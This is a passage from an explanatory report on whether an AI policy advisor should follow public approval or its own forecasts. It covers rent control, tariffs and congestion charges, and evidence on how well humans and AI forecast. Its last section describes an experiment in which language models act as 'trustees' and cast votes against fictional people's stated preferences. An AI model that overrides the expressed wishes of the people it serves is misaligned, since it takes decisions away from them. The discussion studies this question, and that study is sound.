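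Blame looks much more stable. Of the people who took both of the last two surveys, 87% blamed at least one of the same groups both times. This somewhat overstates the stability, because two random picks of three groups out of eleven would overlap about 66% of the time. Still, people who had blamed developers or landlords were likely to do so again, while those who had blamed groups such as environmentalists did so again at close to chance rates. So the public seems to have a fairly settled view of who is at fault but only a vague idea of how the market works.

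### A vote between two games

In a real policy debate, someone can always dispute which answer is correct. In *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects*, Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2016) avoided this problem by having students vote on a policy whose effects the researchers could measure.

Students played a game in pairs. Each student chose to cooperate or defect, under the neutral labels "1" and "2", and earned points worth a third of a dollar each. The policy taxed cooperating by 1 point and defecting by 4 points. A player's earnings were as follows.

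| What the two players do | Points without the tax | Points with the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9 | 8 |
| You cooperate, the other defects | 3 | 2 |
| You defect, the other cooperates | 11 | 7 |
| Both defect | 5 | 1 |

The tax leaves both players better off because it changes what they should do, though it looks like a bad idea because it lowers every number in the table. Without the tax, defecting earns you 2 points more whatever the other player does, so both players should defect and get 5 points each. With the tax, cooperating earns you 1 point more whatever the other player does, so both should cooperate and get 8.

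Dal Bó and colleagues divide this 3-point gain into three parts. If both players kept defecting, you would lose 4 points from the tax. Your own switch to cooperating adds 1 point, and the other player's switch adds 6. The last two parts are equilibrium effects, and a voter who overlooks them will reject the tax.

The students, at Berkeley and Brown, played five rounds of one game, and 528 of them then voted on which game to play for the next five. Of those voters, 53.6% chose the game without the tax. In the later rounds, however, players cooperated 95% of the time with the tax and 23% of the time without it, and they earned an average of 7.66 points a round with the tax and 5.91 without it.

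A dislike of taxes or of change can't fully explain the result. Some students started with the taxed game and heard the other game described in terms of a subsidy, with no mention of a tax. Half of them still voted for the worse game.

The 53.6% figure alone is weak evidence of a systematic mistake, because it is close enough to 50% that the students might have been voting at random. The evidence about their beliefs is stronger. A student who plays well in both games should vote for the tax if they expect it to raise the other players' rate of cooperation by more than 50 percentage points. Students who had started without the tax expected an average increase of 35 points, but the true difference was 76. Those who expected the smallest change were the most likely to vote for the worse game.

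However, students reported their beliefs after voting and may have chosen answers that justified their vote. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment with 192 students. Each would play against a computer that copied the cooperation rates of earlier players, and the researchers fixed the student's own move in each game. The only reasonable basis for the student's vote was then what they expected the computer to do.

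Before the vote, each student saw real results from one of two sets of earlier groups, chosen at random. In one set, 50% of players had cooperated in each game. In the other, 17% had cooperated without the tax and 83% with it. Of the students who saw no difference, 76% voted for the worse game, compared with about 42% of those who saw the large difference. Because the choice was random, the information must have caused the difference in votes, most plausibly by changing what students expected of others.

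These students played a game that involved no landlords or foreigners, so people can overlook equilibrium effects even without the intuitions that Boyer and Petersen describe. Dal Bó and colleagues expect ordinary voters to do worse than students at elite universities, because real policies are far more complicated. But voters can listen to parties, read newspapers and see what has happened in other cities. Experience also helped in the laboratory, where support for the worse game fell when students voted again before each round.

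Voting for a rent cap is like voting to remove the tax, because the direct gain is easier to see than the equilibrium effect.

### When a disagreement isn't a mistake

Some people who reject economists' advice understand the economics but care about something that economists leave out. Blinder (2026), in *Worlds Apart*, argues that economists concentrate on where an economy will eventually settle and dismiss the harm done along the way. Free trade may make a country richer as a whole, but the adjustment can be long, and meanwhile people lose their jobs and communities decline.

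Suppose a trade deal costs a steelworker $20,000 a year for three years and then saves the household $500 a year through cheaper goods. The household would need another 120 years to break even. A steelworker who votes against the deal may understand trade well. An advisor with the outcome objective would wrongly count that vote as a mistake if its forecast started at the new equilibrium and left out the three years of losses.

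People may also reject an efficient policy because they think it unfair. Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice-chair of the US Federal Reserve, thinks that perceived fairness almost always beats efficiency in politics. Research on housing fits this view. Nall and colleagues cite a German study in which about 70% of people supported rent control, with more support among those who considered it fair. They also cite an American experiment in which drawing attention to developers' profits cut support for new housing by 20 percentage points. An objection to developers' profits, like opposition to the death penalty on principle, doesn't depend on a prediction about the policy's effects.

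Others may not object to efficiency but simply not think about it. In one of Blinder's examples, a tax break gives ten people $1 million each and costs 20 million people $1 each. The country loses $10 million overall, but none of the 20 million would spend an evening studying tax law to save a dollar. They have no false belief about the tax break, and perhaps no belief at all. If a pollster asked, they might judge it by whatever the question brought to mind, such as whether the ten people deserved the money.

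Neither fairness nor inattention explains all of the gap on housing. The survey asked what would happen to prices, and someone who thinks developers are greedy can still predict that more homes will lower rents. Respondents also rated price controls as more effective at helping people find homes they can afford, which is a claim about results. Those who were thinking of existing tenants may have been right, though, since such tenants do gain from the cap in the invented town.

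### What each reading means for an advisor

An advisor can tell these cases apart by asking people what they think a policy will do and whether they would want it if it did that, then asking both questions again later.

If people consistently make the same wrong prediction and would drop the policy if they stopped believing it, the two objectives conflict. If people would still want the policy after accepting the forecast, their support reflects their interests or values. An advisor with the outcome objective should then check whether it has left out something they care about, such as the transition, before advising against what they want.

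If people's predictions change from one month to the next, their approval is a poor guide for an advisor, whose recommendation could depend on the week it polled them. People who have only guessed also have little to unlearn. Elmendorf and colleagues report that short videos and economic information changed some respondents' beliefs and preferences by more than is usual in such experiments.

Weak opinions also leave officials some freedom. In an interview with Elmendorf for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Matt Grossmann points out that campaigners for more housing have won a new federal law and changes to state policy, although much of the public still blames landlords and developers for high prices.

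But people can be unsure how a market works and still have a firm preference about what to do. The surveys found stable support for controlling prices, while people seemed less sure whether they wanted more market-rate housing. Their predictions about new supply correlated only weakly with the policies they supported (between about 0 and 0.2). Some even supported both allowing denser building and banning market-rate homes on sites that could later hold subsidised ones.

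People are therefore likely to be confused by an advisor that recommends more building, but they will oppose one that recommends against a rent cap. If they want the cap mainly because they think landlords charge too much, teaching them how supply affects rents may correct their predictions without changing their vote.

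## What happened when popular policies rested on mistaken beliefs

Surveys can show that people misjudge how a policy works, but not how much harm the mistake does. To measure that harm, economists compare people or places that a popular policy affected with similar ones it didn't affect. They have made many such comparisons for rent control, and one of the clearest comes from San Francisco.

### Rent control in San Francisco

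San Francisco began limiting rent increases in 1979 but exempted buildings with four or fewer homes if the owner lived in one of them. Small buildings held about 44% of the city's rental housing, and businesses learned to keep the exemption by selling a small share of a building to a resident. In November 1994 voters narrowly passed a ballot measure that ended the exemption. Supporters argued that large businesses now owned most of these buildings, but this argument didn't cover how the owners would respond to a cap.

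The cap still left out anything built after June 1979. In *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*, Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2018) used this cut-off and address records to follow people who were renting in small buildings at the end of 1993. Those in older buildings gained a limit on their rent increases, while those in buildings from the 1980s didn't. The two groups had moved at similar rates before the vote, and the researchers compared people in the same postal district, so later differences between the groups are probably due to the cap.

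The cap benefited sitting tenants. Between five and ten years after the vote, 18% of tenants without a cap still lived at the same address. The cap raised this share by 3.5 percentage points, or about a fifth. It also made tenants 4.5 points more likely to still live in San Francisco, so many of those who kept their flats because of the cap would otherwise have left the city. Over the whole period, the cap raised the likelihood of staying in San Francisco by 2.8 points for white tenants, 6.4 for Asian tenants, 10.1 for Hispanic tenants and 10.7 for Black tenants, though the researchers inferred race from names and addresses. Older tenants and those who had already lived in their homes for years gained most. For someone whose job, friends and children's school are all nearby, a cap works as insurance against a large rent increase, and such insurance is hard to get any other way.

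Owners of buildings newly covered by the rent cap became 8 percentage points more likely to convert them to condominiums or a similar form of shared ownership. Others demolished and rebuilt, because new buildings were exempt. The number of renters in the affected buildings fell by 15%, and the number living under the cap fell by 25%. The upgraded homes attracted people with incomes at least 18% higher, judging by the neighbourhoods they came from. Where house prices rose fastest, the cap even made older tenants who had moved in recently less likely to keep their homes, probably because landlords evicted them or paid them to leave.

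Diamond and colleagues estimated that the loss of rental housing raised rents across the city by 5.1%. The comparison can't show this effect directly, since both groups of buildings belonged to the same market. In a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Diamond and colleagues put the cost to tenants at $2.9 billion in present value. People who moved to the city later bear 42% of it. Those who lived there in 1994 bear the other 58%, or about $1.7 billion, but as a group they still seem to have gained overall, because the tenants with a cap gained more than that.

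Many of the renters who voted for the measure may therefore have judged their own interests correctly, like the sitting tenants in the invented town who still want the cap after accepting the forecast. Apart from landlords, the clearest losers were future residents, who, as Diamond and colleagues point out, don't vote in local elections. An advisor that counted only current residents could have defended the measure, at least if it gave landlords little weight, but counting future residents too would have given it a strong reason to look for an alternative. The researchers suggest that the government could instead insure tenants against large rent increases, which would protect them without giving landlords a reason to leave the market.

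### A stricter cap in St. Paul

In November 2021, voters in St. Paul, Minnesota, adopted a much stricter rule, which capped rent increases at 3% a year regardless of inflation. The cap applied to new buildings and remained in force when a new tenant moved in. The measure passed by 53% to 47%. But only 58,546 of about 210,000 voting-age citizens voted, according to *The Redistribution of Housing Wealth Caused by Rent Control* (Ahern and Giacoletti, 2024), so only about 15% of voting-age citizens voted for the measure.

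Ahern and Giacoletti measured the law's effects through property prices, which should fall quickly if buyers expect lower rents or a less attractive city. They compared St. Paul with the surrounding area using nearly 170,000 sales between January 2018 and July 2022. They left out Minneapolis because it voted on its own rent measure the same day. In the nine months after the law passed, property values in St. Paul fell by 4.4% to 5.8% relative to the surrounding area. Rental properties lost 7% to 8% more than similar owner-occupied homes, and buildings with at least eight flats lost more than 13%.

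If a landlord's loss from lower future rents is the tenant's gain, renters as a group gained and owners lost. Renters with incomes below $22,500 gained about $2,667, while those with incomes above $90,000 gained about $15,563. Ahern and Giacoletti attribute the difference to faster expected rent growth in richer areas, where a 3% limit saves tenants more. Owner-occupiers bore the largest share of the total loss, although the law didn't regulate their homes. Small and large landlords lost about the same share of their property's value.

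An earlier version, *Robbing Peter to Pay Paul?* (2022), concluded that if the law was meant to move wealth from rich to poor, it had done the opposite. The later version is more favourable to the law's supporters. It reports that low-income tenants gained and that landlords had higher incomes than tenants on average, but also that the richest tenants gained most. Both versions measure buyers' expectations in the first months, and the city began to weaken the law in April 2022.

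Critics of the law most often point to the fall in building. St. Paul issued permits for more than 2,000 homes in both 2020 and 2021, then for 1,169 in 2022, 1,204 in 2023, 404 in 2024 and 357 in 2025, according to *Housing policies in Saint Paul yield mixed results, data and developers say*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis article by Hembre, Starling and Xu (2026). Developers told Hembre and colleagues that investors had become reluctant to put money into the city, and the builders of one large apartment block stopped work for several years.

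It is hard to tell how much rent control contributed to the decline in St. Paul, because building also fell 90% from its pre-pandemic peak in Minneapolis, which has no rent control, according to Axios' *St. Paul's rent control policy faces another rollback* (2025). The timing is also inconclusive. Permits in St. Paul nearly halved in the year after the vote, when the cap still applied to new buildings, but the steepest fall came in 2024, a year after the council had exempted new buildings for 20 years. Investors may have feared that the city would change the rules again, or expensive loans may have stopped projects that would have failed in any city. Hembre and colleagues acknowledge that they have no hard data on the cause.

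The cap's effect on typical rents is also unclear. After inflation, they fell by 10% between October 2020 and March 2026, but the decline began a year before the vote. Axios found that rents in St. Paul had recently grown about as fast as in Minneapolis, or slightly faster.

Averages like these don't measure the security that a rent cap gives current tenants. Cole Hanson (2026), in *St. Paul’s Rent Stabilization Works Quietly. The Exceptions, Less So*, writes as a tenant that a 3% limit makes it possible to plan for a family and a career. Hanson's current building, which opened in 2022, is now exempt from the limit. The rent there rose 10% this year, so Hanson is moving to an older building that the limit covers.

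Even in older buildings, landlords can apply for larger increases. By Hanson's count, the city approved 721 of 844 applications in the first 14 months, and tenants have filed fewer than 50 appeals since 2022. But landlords seldom use their right to raise the rent further when a tenant leaves. Hembre and colleagues were told that owners documented fewer than 900 such vacancies in 2024, when more than 18,000 households probably moved out. So many new tenants may also benefit from a capped rent.

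The median sale price of a flat in an apartment building fell by 36% after inflation between 2020 and 2025. Rent control is only one possible cause, since building owners also report rising costs for security, insurance and taxes. As apartment buildings lose value, homeowners pay a larger share of the city's property tax, an effect few voters are likely to have considered. The yearly bill on the median-priced house rose from $3,442 to $4,264.

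In 2025 the council voted 4–3 to permanently exempt newer buildings, CBS News (2025) reported. Saura Jost, the change's lead author, had campaigned for the original measure. According to Twin Cities Business' *St. Paul’s Rent Control Relaxed In Response to Development Downturn*, Jost had wanted to keep renters in their homes, and blamed the fall in building only partly on rent control. She seems to have kept that aim but changed her view of how to achieve it. An advisor could have asked residents before the vote whether they wanted the cap to cover homes not yet built.

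### Strict caps and mild ones

Two cities are too few to show how rent control usually works. *Rent Control Effects through the Lens of Empirical Research* (Kholodilin, 2024) reviews the studies published since the 1960s. *Rent Control* (2024), Kholodilin's summary for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, counts the studies' findings as follows.

| Effect of rent control on | Studies | Found a decrease | Found no effect | Found an increase |
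|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents in controlled homes | 65 | 56 | 6 | 3 |
| Rents in uncontrolled homes | 17 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Supply of rental housing | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Construction | 16 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| Housing quality | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| How often people move | 26 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Home ownership | 22 | 5 | 4 | 13 |

The public is right that rent control lowers rents for the people it covers, as most studies find (first row). Supporters are mistaken if they expect nothing else to change, though some of the other effects aren't clearly bad. When people move less often, a widow may stay in a flat that is too large for her while a family searches for one, but a tenant may also keep a home near work. Kholodilin treats another effect, higher home ownership, as a matter for political judgement.

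A count like this weighs weak and strong studies equally and doesn't measure the size of the effects. It also combines very different laws, and recent research suggests that the details matter a great deal. *All Things in Moderation, Including Rent Control?*, an article in UCLA Anderson Review, describes a 2026 study of San Diego by Stuart Gabriel and Sayantani. A 2019 California law limits yearly rent increases there to 5% plus inflation, with a maximum of 10%. It exempts buildings less than 15 years old and lets landlords charge the market rent when a tenant leaves. Gabriel and Sayantani compared apartment buildings under the law with exempt ones and found no significant difference in conversions to condominiums.

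That result is good news for supporters of mild caps, but no one knows how much the law has helped tenants. California doesn't record the increases landlords ask for at lease renewal, and most would probably have stayed below 10% anyway. The law may do little harm because it seldom changes what landlords charge, though it still gives tenants some protection against a sudden jump.

Evidence from Europe is less favourable. *The supply side effects of rent controls* compares Irish homes on either side of the boundaries of controlled areas between 2010 and 2023, and finds that landlords left the rental market after controls began. *Effectiveness of Rent Controls* (Perez Garcia, 2026) compares towns in Catalonia before and after controls began in 2024. It finds that the number of tenancy agreements fell, with less robust evidence that rents grew more slowly. A fall in new agreements could mean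 that landlords withdrew flats, that tenants stayed put, or both. Tenants do seem to stay longer in Californian cities with rent control. *How Rent-Control Intensity Relates to Tenant Outcomes in California Cities, 2010–2019* finds that the share of households that moved was about five percentage points lower there, but this is a correlation, and other differences between the cities may explain it.

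An advisor that opposed all rent control would therefore go beyond the evidence. The case against a permanent 3% cap that includes new buildings is much stronger than the case against a 10% cap that exempts them. If a poll asks only whether people favour rent control, an advisor can't tell which of these policies they have in mind.

### Tariffs

Tariffs appeal to a similar intuition, that foreigners will pay and domestic workers will gain. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2024, 56% of registered voters said they were more likely to support a candidate who proposed a 10% tariff on all imports and 60% on Chinese goods. In April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs of at least 10% on imports from almost every country. The Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre, forecast that the year's tariffs to that point would raise consumer prices by 2.3% in the short run, costing the average household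 $3,800 a year.

The actual effect was smaller at first. In *Tracking the Short-Run Price Impact of U.S. Tariffs* (2025), Alberto Cavallo, Paola Llamas and Franco Vazquez used prices at large American retailers to estimate that tariffs had added about 0.7 percentage points to consumer prices by the autumn. This doesn't mean that the forecast was wrong by a factor of three, because the government had lowered or postponed many of the tariffs, and businesses had absorbed some of the cost or sold stock imported earlier. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that an emergency-powers law didn't authorise many of the tariffs, and the government turned to other laws. These policy changes make it hard to judge how accurate the forecast was.

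Opinion turned against the tariffs before prices rose. The Pew Research Center found that 59% of Americans disapproved of the increases in April 2025 and 61% in August. The two polls asked different questions, so comparing them doesn't show how many people changed their minds. But most of the opposition already existed in April, before the new tariffs could have affected many shop prices, so people must have been reacting to something other than their own shopping bills, such as news coverage or their view of the president.

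The tariffs of Trump's first term have had longer to show results. In *The Production Relocation and Price Effects of US Trade Policy* (2020), Aaron Flaaen, Ali Hortaçsu and Felix Tintelnot studied the 2018 tariffs on washing machines by comparing their prices with those of other appliances. Washing machines became about 12% more expensive, and so did dryers, which had no new tariff but which shops usually sell alongside washers. The tariffs created about 1,800 jobs and cost consumers roughly $815,000 a year per job. Domestic producers and the workers who got those jobs gained, while everyone who bought a machine paid a little more.

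Voters in protected regions seem to have valued the tariffs anyway. *Help for the Heartland?* (2024), by David Autor and colleagues, compared American regions by how much the 2018–19 tariffs protected their industries. The tariffs didn't noticeably raise employment in the protected regions, and foreign retaliation reduced it in others, mainly in farming. Yet people in the protected regions became more likely to support Trump and the Republican party. They may have believed the tariffs had worked, or welcomed a government that took their side.

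### Congestion charging in Stockholm and New York

Mistaken beliefs can also make a good policy unpopular. A congestion charge makes drivers pay to enter a crowded area at busy times. The payment is obvious in advance, but the faster journeys depend on other people driving less. Voters may overlook such equilibrium effects, as many of the Berkeley and Brown students did.

Stockholm tested a congestion charge from January to July 2006, before holding a vote on it. Drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor each time they crossed into or out of the inner city on a weekday, up to 60 kronor a day. *The Stockholm Congestion Charges – 5 Years On* (2012), by Maria Börjesson, Jonas Eliasson and colleagues, reports that traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, largely returned when the trial ended, and fell again when the charge became permanent in August 2007. Because traffic changed each time the charge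 started or stopped, coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

Support rose as well. Just over a third of residents backed the charge shortly before the trial. About 53% of valid votes in the city favoured it in the September 2006 referendum, and around 70% supported it five years later. But voters in most of the surrounding municipalities that held their own referendums rejected it. Many of these voters had to pay to reach the city but didn't live on the quieter streets.

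An advisor that followed residents' opinions in 2005 would have recommended against the charge, and most residents would have disagreed with that advice by 2011. In Greater Manchester, people voted on a proposed charge in 2008 without first having a trial, and 79% rejected it.

New York's experience has been similar so far, though less decisive. Since January 2025 most cars have paid $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street during the day. The city's transport authority reported that about 11% fewer vehicles entered in the first year. In *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), Cody Cook and colleagues compared traffic there with that in other American cities and found that speeds inside the zone rose by more than 10%. People who kept driving in the zone saved time, and public transport gained revenue, but people who had to drive and could barely afford the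 toll were worse off.

In December 2024, a month before the toll began, a Siena poll found that 51% of New York State voters opposed it and 29% supported it. By March 2025, 42% of New York City voters wanted to keep it and 35% wanted to end it, but voters statewide still leaned towards ending it. These polls asked different questions, and city voters already liked the toll more than other New Yorkers did, so they don't measure exactly how much opinion changed.

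Research in Gothenburg suggests that support for the charge rose mainly because people prefer whatever is already in place, rather than because they saw it work and corrected their beliefs. Gothenburg introduced a charge in 2013, and support rose there too, although 57% voted against it in an advisory referendum in 2014. *Why Experience Changes Attitudes to Congestion Pricing* (2016), by Börjesson, Eliasson and Carl Hamilton, based this conclusion on surveys of residents before and after the charge began. It also tested other explanations, including that the benefits had been larger than people expected.

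If so, support after the fact is also a flawed guide. Familiarity could raise support for a harmful policy as much as for a useful one, and rent control has remained very popular around San Francisco. Stockholm's charge was a success because traffic fell, and the later polls show only that residents tolerated it. An advisor should therefore measure results and approval separately, even after a policy has started.

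### When a trial can settle the matter

These cases can't show how often popular policies fail. They come from policies whose results economists could measure, and researchers are more likely to study a policy that is already controversial. Governments also make serious mistakes without public pressure, as the British Ministry of Justice did with its probation contracts. A fair test of the endorsement objective would record public support and expert forecasts for a large set of proposals in advance, then compare both with the results.

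Stockholm's experience suggests that an advisor could recommend a trial instead of choosing between the public's belief and its own forecast. People who doubt a policy may agree to test it for six months if they know they can vote on it afterwards.

A trial works best when the costs and benefits appear quickly and the government can reverse the policy. A toll meets both conditions, but a tariff meets them only in part, since it can raise prices within months while a new factory may take years to build. Rent control is poorly suited to a trial because tenants save money from the first renewal, while landlords sell, convert and rebuild over many years. A two-year trial after San Francisco's vote would have shown tenants keeping their homes but little of the eventual loss of rental housing, and ending the cap then wouldn't have turned condominiums back into rented flats.

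## Whether an AI can judge policies better than the public

When a trial can't settle whether a policy works, an advisor with the outcome objective has to rely on its forecast. Even a very uncertain forecast is worth following if acting on it leaves people better off on average than acting on what the public believes.

### How reliable a forecast has to be

Suppose that either the public or the advisor is exactly right about the rent cap in the invented town. If the public is right, rejecting the cap costs the town $560,000 a year. If the advisor is right, rejecting it saves $515,000. With p as the chance that the advisor is right, rejecting the cap is better on average if

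p × $515,000 > (1 − p) × $560,000

This holds when p is above 560 / (560 + 515), or about 52%. More generally, p has to be above G / (G + L), where G is the policy's net gain if the public is right and L is its net loss if the advisor is right. The threshold changes a great deal with the stakes:

| Whose gains and losses count | Yearly gain if the public is right | Yearly loss if the advisor is right | How sure the advisor must be |
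|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, equally | $560,000 | $515,000 | 52% |
| Everyone's except the owners' | $960,000 | $115,000 | 89% |
| Everyone's except the home-seekers' | $260,000 | $15,000 | 95% |
| Everyone's, if lasting damage doubles the loss | $560,000 | $1,030,000 | 35% |

The first three rows use the same forecast of how landlords will behave. But a town that doesn't mind owners' losses should be much surer that the advisor is right before it gives up the cap, because by its standards the cap does more good if the public is right and less harm if the advisor is right.

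These thresholds should be compared with how often the advisor is right when it disagrees with the public, not with its overall success rate. Suppose an advisor is right about 70% of policies, the public is right about 60%, and their errors are independent. Only the advisor is right on 28% of policies (0.7 × 0.4), and only the public is right on 18% (0.3 × 0.6), so the advisor is right in 61% of their disagreements (28/46). If the public is right only 40% of the time, as it may be on some questions about housing, the figure rises to 78%. The advisor therefore deserves more trust on topics where the public tends to share a mistake.

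Forecasts can also be right about the direction of an effect and wrong about its size. If the truth lay halfway between the two beliefs about the cap, the town would gain $22,500 a year from it. The advisor would then be wrong to oppose the cap, even though it had correctly predicted that some landlords would sell.

### The record of human experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going. As Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Tetlock collected checkable political and economic predictions from experts and waited to see which came true. By 2005 he had found that the experts did barely better than chance. He later identified a small group of people who forecast well, whom he called superforecasters.

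Social scientists haven't done much better on their own subject. UCLA Anderson Review describes two tournaments in which academics made monthly forecasts of social change for a year. They were encouraged to use data, but were no more accurate than members of the public. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examines predictions of the results of 100 research projects. The average forecast was a useful guide, though it overstated the effects. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but experts in the relevant field were no more accurate than other forecasters, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate.

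Much of this evidence is about predicting what will happen, but an advisor needs to know what a policy would change. An economist may be unable to predict rents in five years, because they depend on interest rates and migration, and still be right that a strict cap would reduce the number of flats to let. Tetlock's results are therefore a stronger reason to distrust confident forecasts than to dismiss what economists have learned from comparing places with and without rent control.

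Experts can also be right about a policy's total effect and wrong about who it will hurt. Many economists expected American workers who lost factory jobs to Chinese imports to find other work fairly quickly, moving if necessary. In *The China Shock* (2016), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that wages and employment in the most exposed areas stayed low for at least a decade. This doesn't show that trade with China made the United States poorer overall. But an advisor that relied on the economists' assumption would have understated the losses in those areas, even if it had chosen well whose outcomes to count.

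### How well AI predicts events

The best AI systems now predict events about as well as superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a test called ForecastBench, on which someone who always answers 50% scores 50 and someone who is always certain and right scores 100. Harford reports that in late 2026 the typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8 and an ordinary person 62.8. Language models without special preparation scored a little over 61, so an official who asks a chatbot may get a forecast no better than an ordinary person's.

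The comparison is weakened because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, while the AI systems answered different questions later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* explains that a statistical adjustment makes up for this but becomes less reliable over time.

*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, raises two more objections, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. First, the superforecasters worked largely alone, and they do better in teams. Second, the AI systems may be copying betting markets. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated almost perfectly (0.994) with the market prices it was given. Copying would matter a lot for policy advice, because a question like the effect of a small town's rent cap has no betting market to copy.

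*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) describes a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus that uses up-to-date human predictions. In summer 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be luck, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The four best individual forecasters were still human. A team of all 274 AI systems lost by 12 points, which qualifies Špecián's suggestion that assemblies consult several models, because extra models help only if they are good.

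Both humans and AI forecast less accurately when the past is a poor guide. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and AI has since solved one. They could similarly misjudge the effects of a policy that no government has tried.

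### From events to the effects of a policy

An advisor has to answer conditional questions, such as how many flats will be available to rent with and without a cap. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. They are preparing a new test.

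Even a good conditional forecast can mislead, as Hanson's betting markets would if towns adopted caps mainly during housing crises. Alexander describes a possible remedy in which the AI forecasts the outcome for every combination of relevant circumstances, then compares cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to work through but easy for an AI. The method still depends on someone thinking of the right circumstances, and no study has measured how well it works.

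An AI's ability to predict a policy's effects is hard to test because no one can observe the same town both with and without a rent cap. The institute's researchers are therefore using *Freeciv*, a computer game about building a civilisation. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what that decision caused. The game is much simpler than a housing market, but it might show how much less accurate AI is at predicting what a decision would change than at predicting what will happen.

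The best evidence on real interventions comes from Vivalt (2026), *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* Vivalt gave six models plans that economists had published before running experiments and asked the models to predict the results. Vivalt included only studies whose results came out after each model's training data ended, and the models couldn't search the web. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

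The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, a unit based on how much an outcome varies between people. If yearly earnings in a group have a standard deviation of $20,000, that error is about $1,060. The errors are small partly because the effects themselves are small, so it is fairer to compare the model with simple predictions. Its average squared error was 47% lower than that of always predicting no effect, and 39% lower than that of predicting the average effect in the other papers.

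The models also estimated their own uncertainty well. Vivalt asked them for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, and for the oldest, GPT-5.1, 65% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors. This is useful in an advisor because the break-even calculation requires an accurate estimate of how likely the forecast is to be right.

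But these results don't show that AI would be right about the rent cap. Of the 39 papers that Vivalt first selected, 37 reported experiments that assigned people or groups at random. Such experiments often leave out equilibrium effects. If researchers capped the rents of 50 tenants chosen at random, they would see those tenants save money but learn little about how a cap on every flat would change the number of flats to let. An AI that predicts such experiments well has therefore mostly shown that it can predict direct effects, which the public also tends to notice. The other two papers studied school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food aid, but two papers are too few to judge how well AI predicts the effects of laws.

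Vivalt also compared the models with simple statistical rules, not with people. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, did compare a model with people, though it was the much older GPT-4. They had it simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments, then compared the simulated answers across conditions to predict the effects. The predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people, but they exaggerated the effects, as human forecasters do. An advisor with this fault might correctly predict that a cap will make landlords sell, but overestimate how many and so oppose a mild cap that would do little harm.

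### Predicting behaviour by simulating people

Simulated people have done badly at predicting what real people do outside surveys. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the results of two field experiments that encouraged people in rural Ghana and in Sweden to get vaccinated against COVID-19. They used GPT-4o and four small open models, all much less capable than the systems in Vivalt's study. Given a description of a participant and the encouragement they received, each model estimated the chance that the participant would get vaccinated.

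In Sweden, offering people 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among participants in the test. After training on related experiments and surveys, the four open models predicted changes of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. GPT-4o's prediction of 4.2 points was close, but the study had already been published when its developer trained it.

Batistoni and colleagues then trained the open models on a fifth of the participants in each experiment and tested them on others. The models now predicted overall vaccination rates well, but given how noisy the data were, their predictions of the encouragement's effect were no better than a forecast of no effect. In Sweden, the models largely repeated the results of their small training sample. They also predicted to some extent which Swedes would get vaccinated, but a simple statistical formula using four questions about attitudes to vaccines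 did about as well.

A simulated town could fail in the same way. It might match residents' current rents, incomes and opinions and still be wrong about how landlords would react to a rent cap. A council shouldn't treat a simulation as evidence about a policy's effects merely because it describes the town accurately.

### AI delegates and trustees

The experiment by Fulay and colleagues shows in more detail what happens when a model judges people's interests for them. Language models voted on 15 policies on behalf of 100 fictional Americans (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). Experts largely agree on five of the policies (carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination) but not on the other ten, which include the minimum wage and abortion. Each policy also had a reversed version, so that a "yes" to one meant a "no" to the other.

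Delegates answered one of five versions of the question "How would this person vote on the given issue?" Trustees scored each outcome for the person from 0 to 100. In half of the trustee prompts, the model gave one score for the short term and one for the long term, and the researchers combined them into the total that decided the vote:

U = α × (short-term score) + (1 − α) × (long-term score)

In the other half, the model scored six successive five-year periods. To make the trustee more impatient, the researchers gave later periods less weight.

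Maria, one of the fictional voters, is a Republican who cares for her elderly parents. As her delegate, the model voted against universal healthcare because she believes in individual responsibility. As her trustee, it scored adopting the policy at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and rejecting it at 75 in the short term and 50 in the long term. It therefore voted for universal healthcare only when the long term counted for more than half of the total weight.

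The table covers trustees that gave most weight to the long term. The first two columns of figures show agreement with the model's default answer. The last two show agreement with experts, averaged over both wordings of the five policies.

| Model | Contested policies: delegate | Contested policies: trustee | Expert consensus: delegate | Expert consensus: trustee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% | 80% | 98% |
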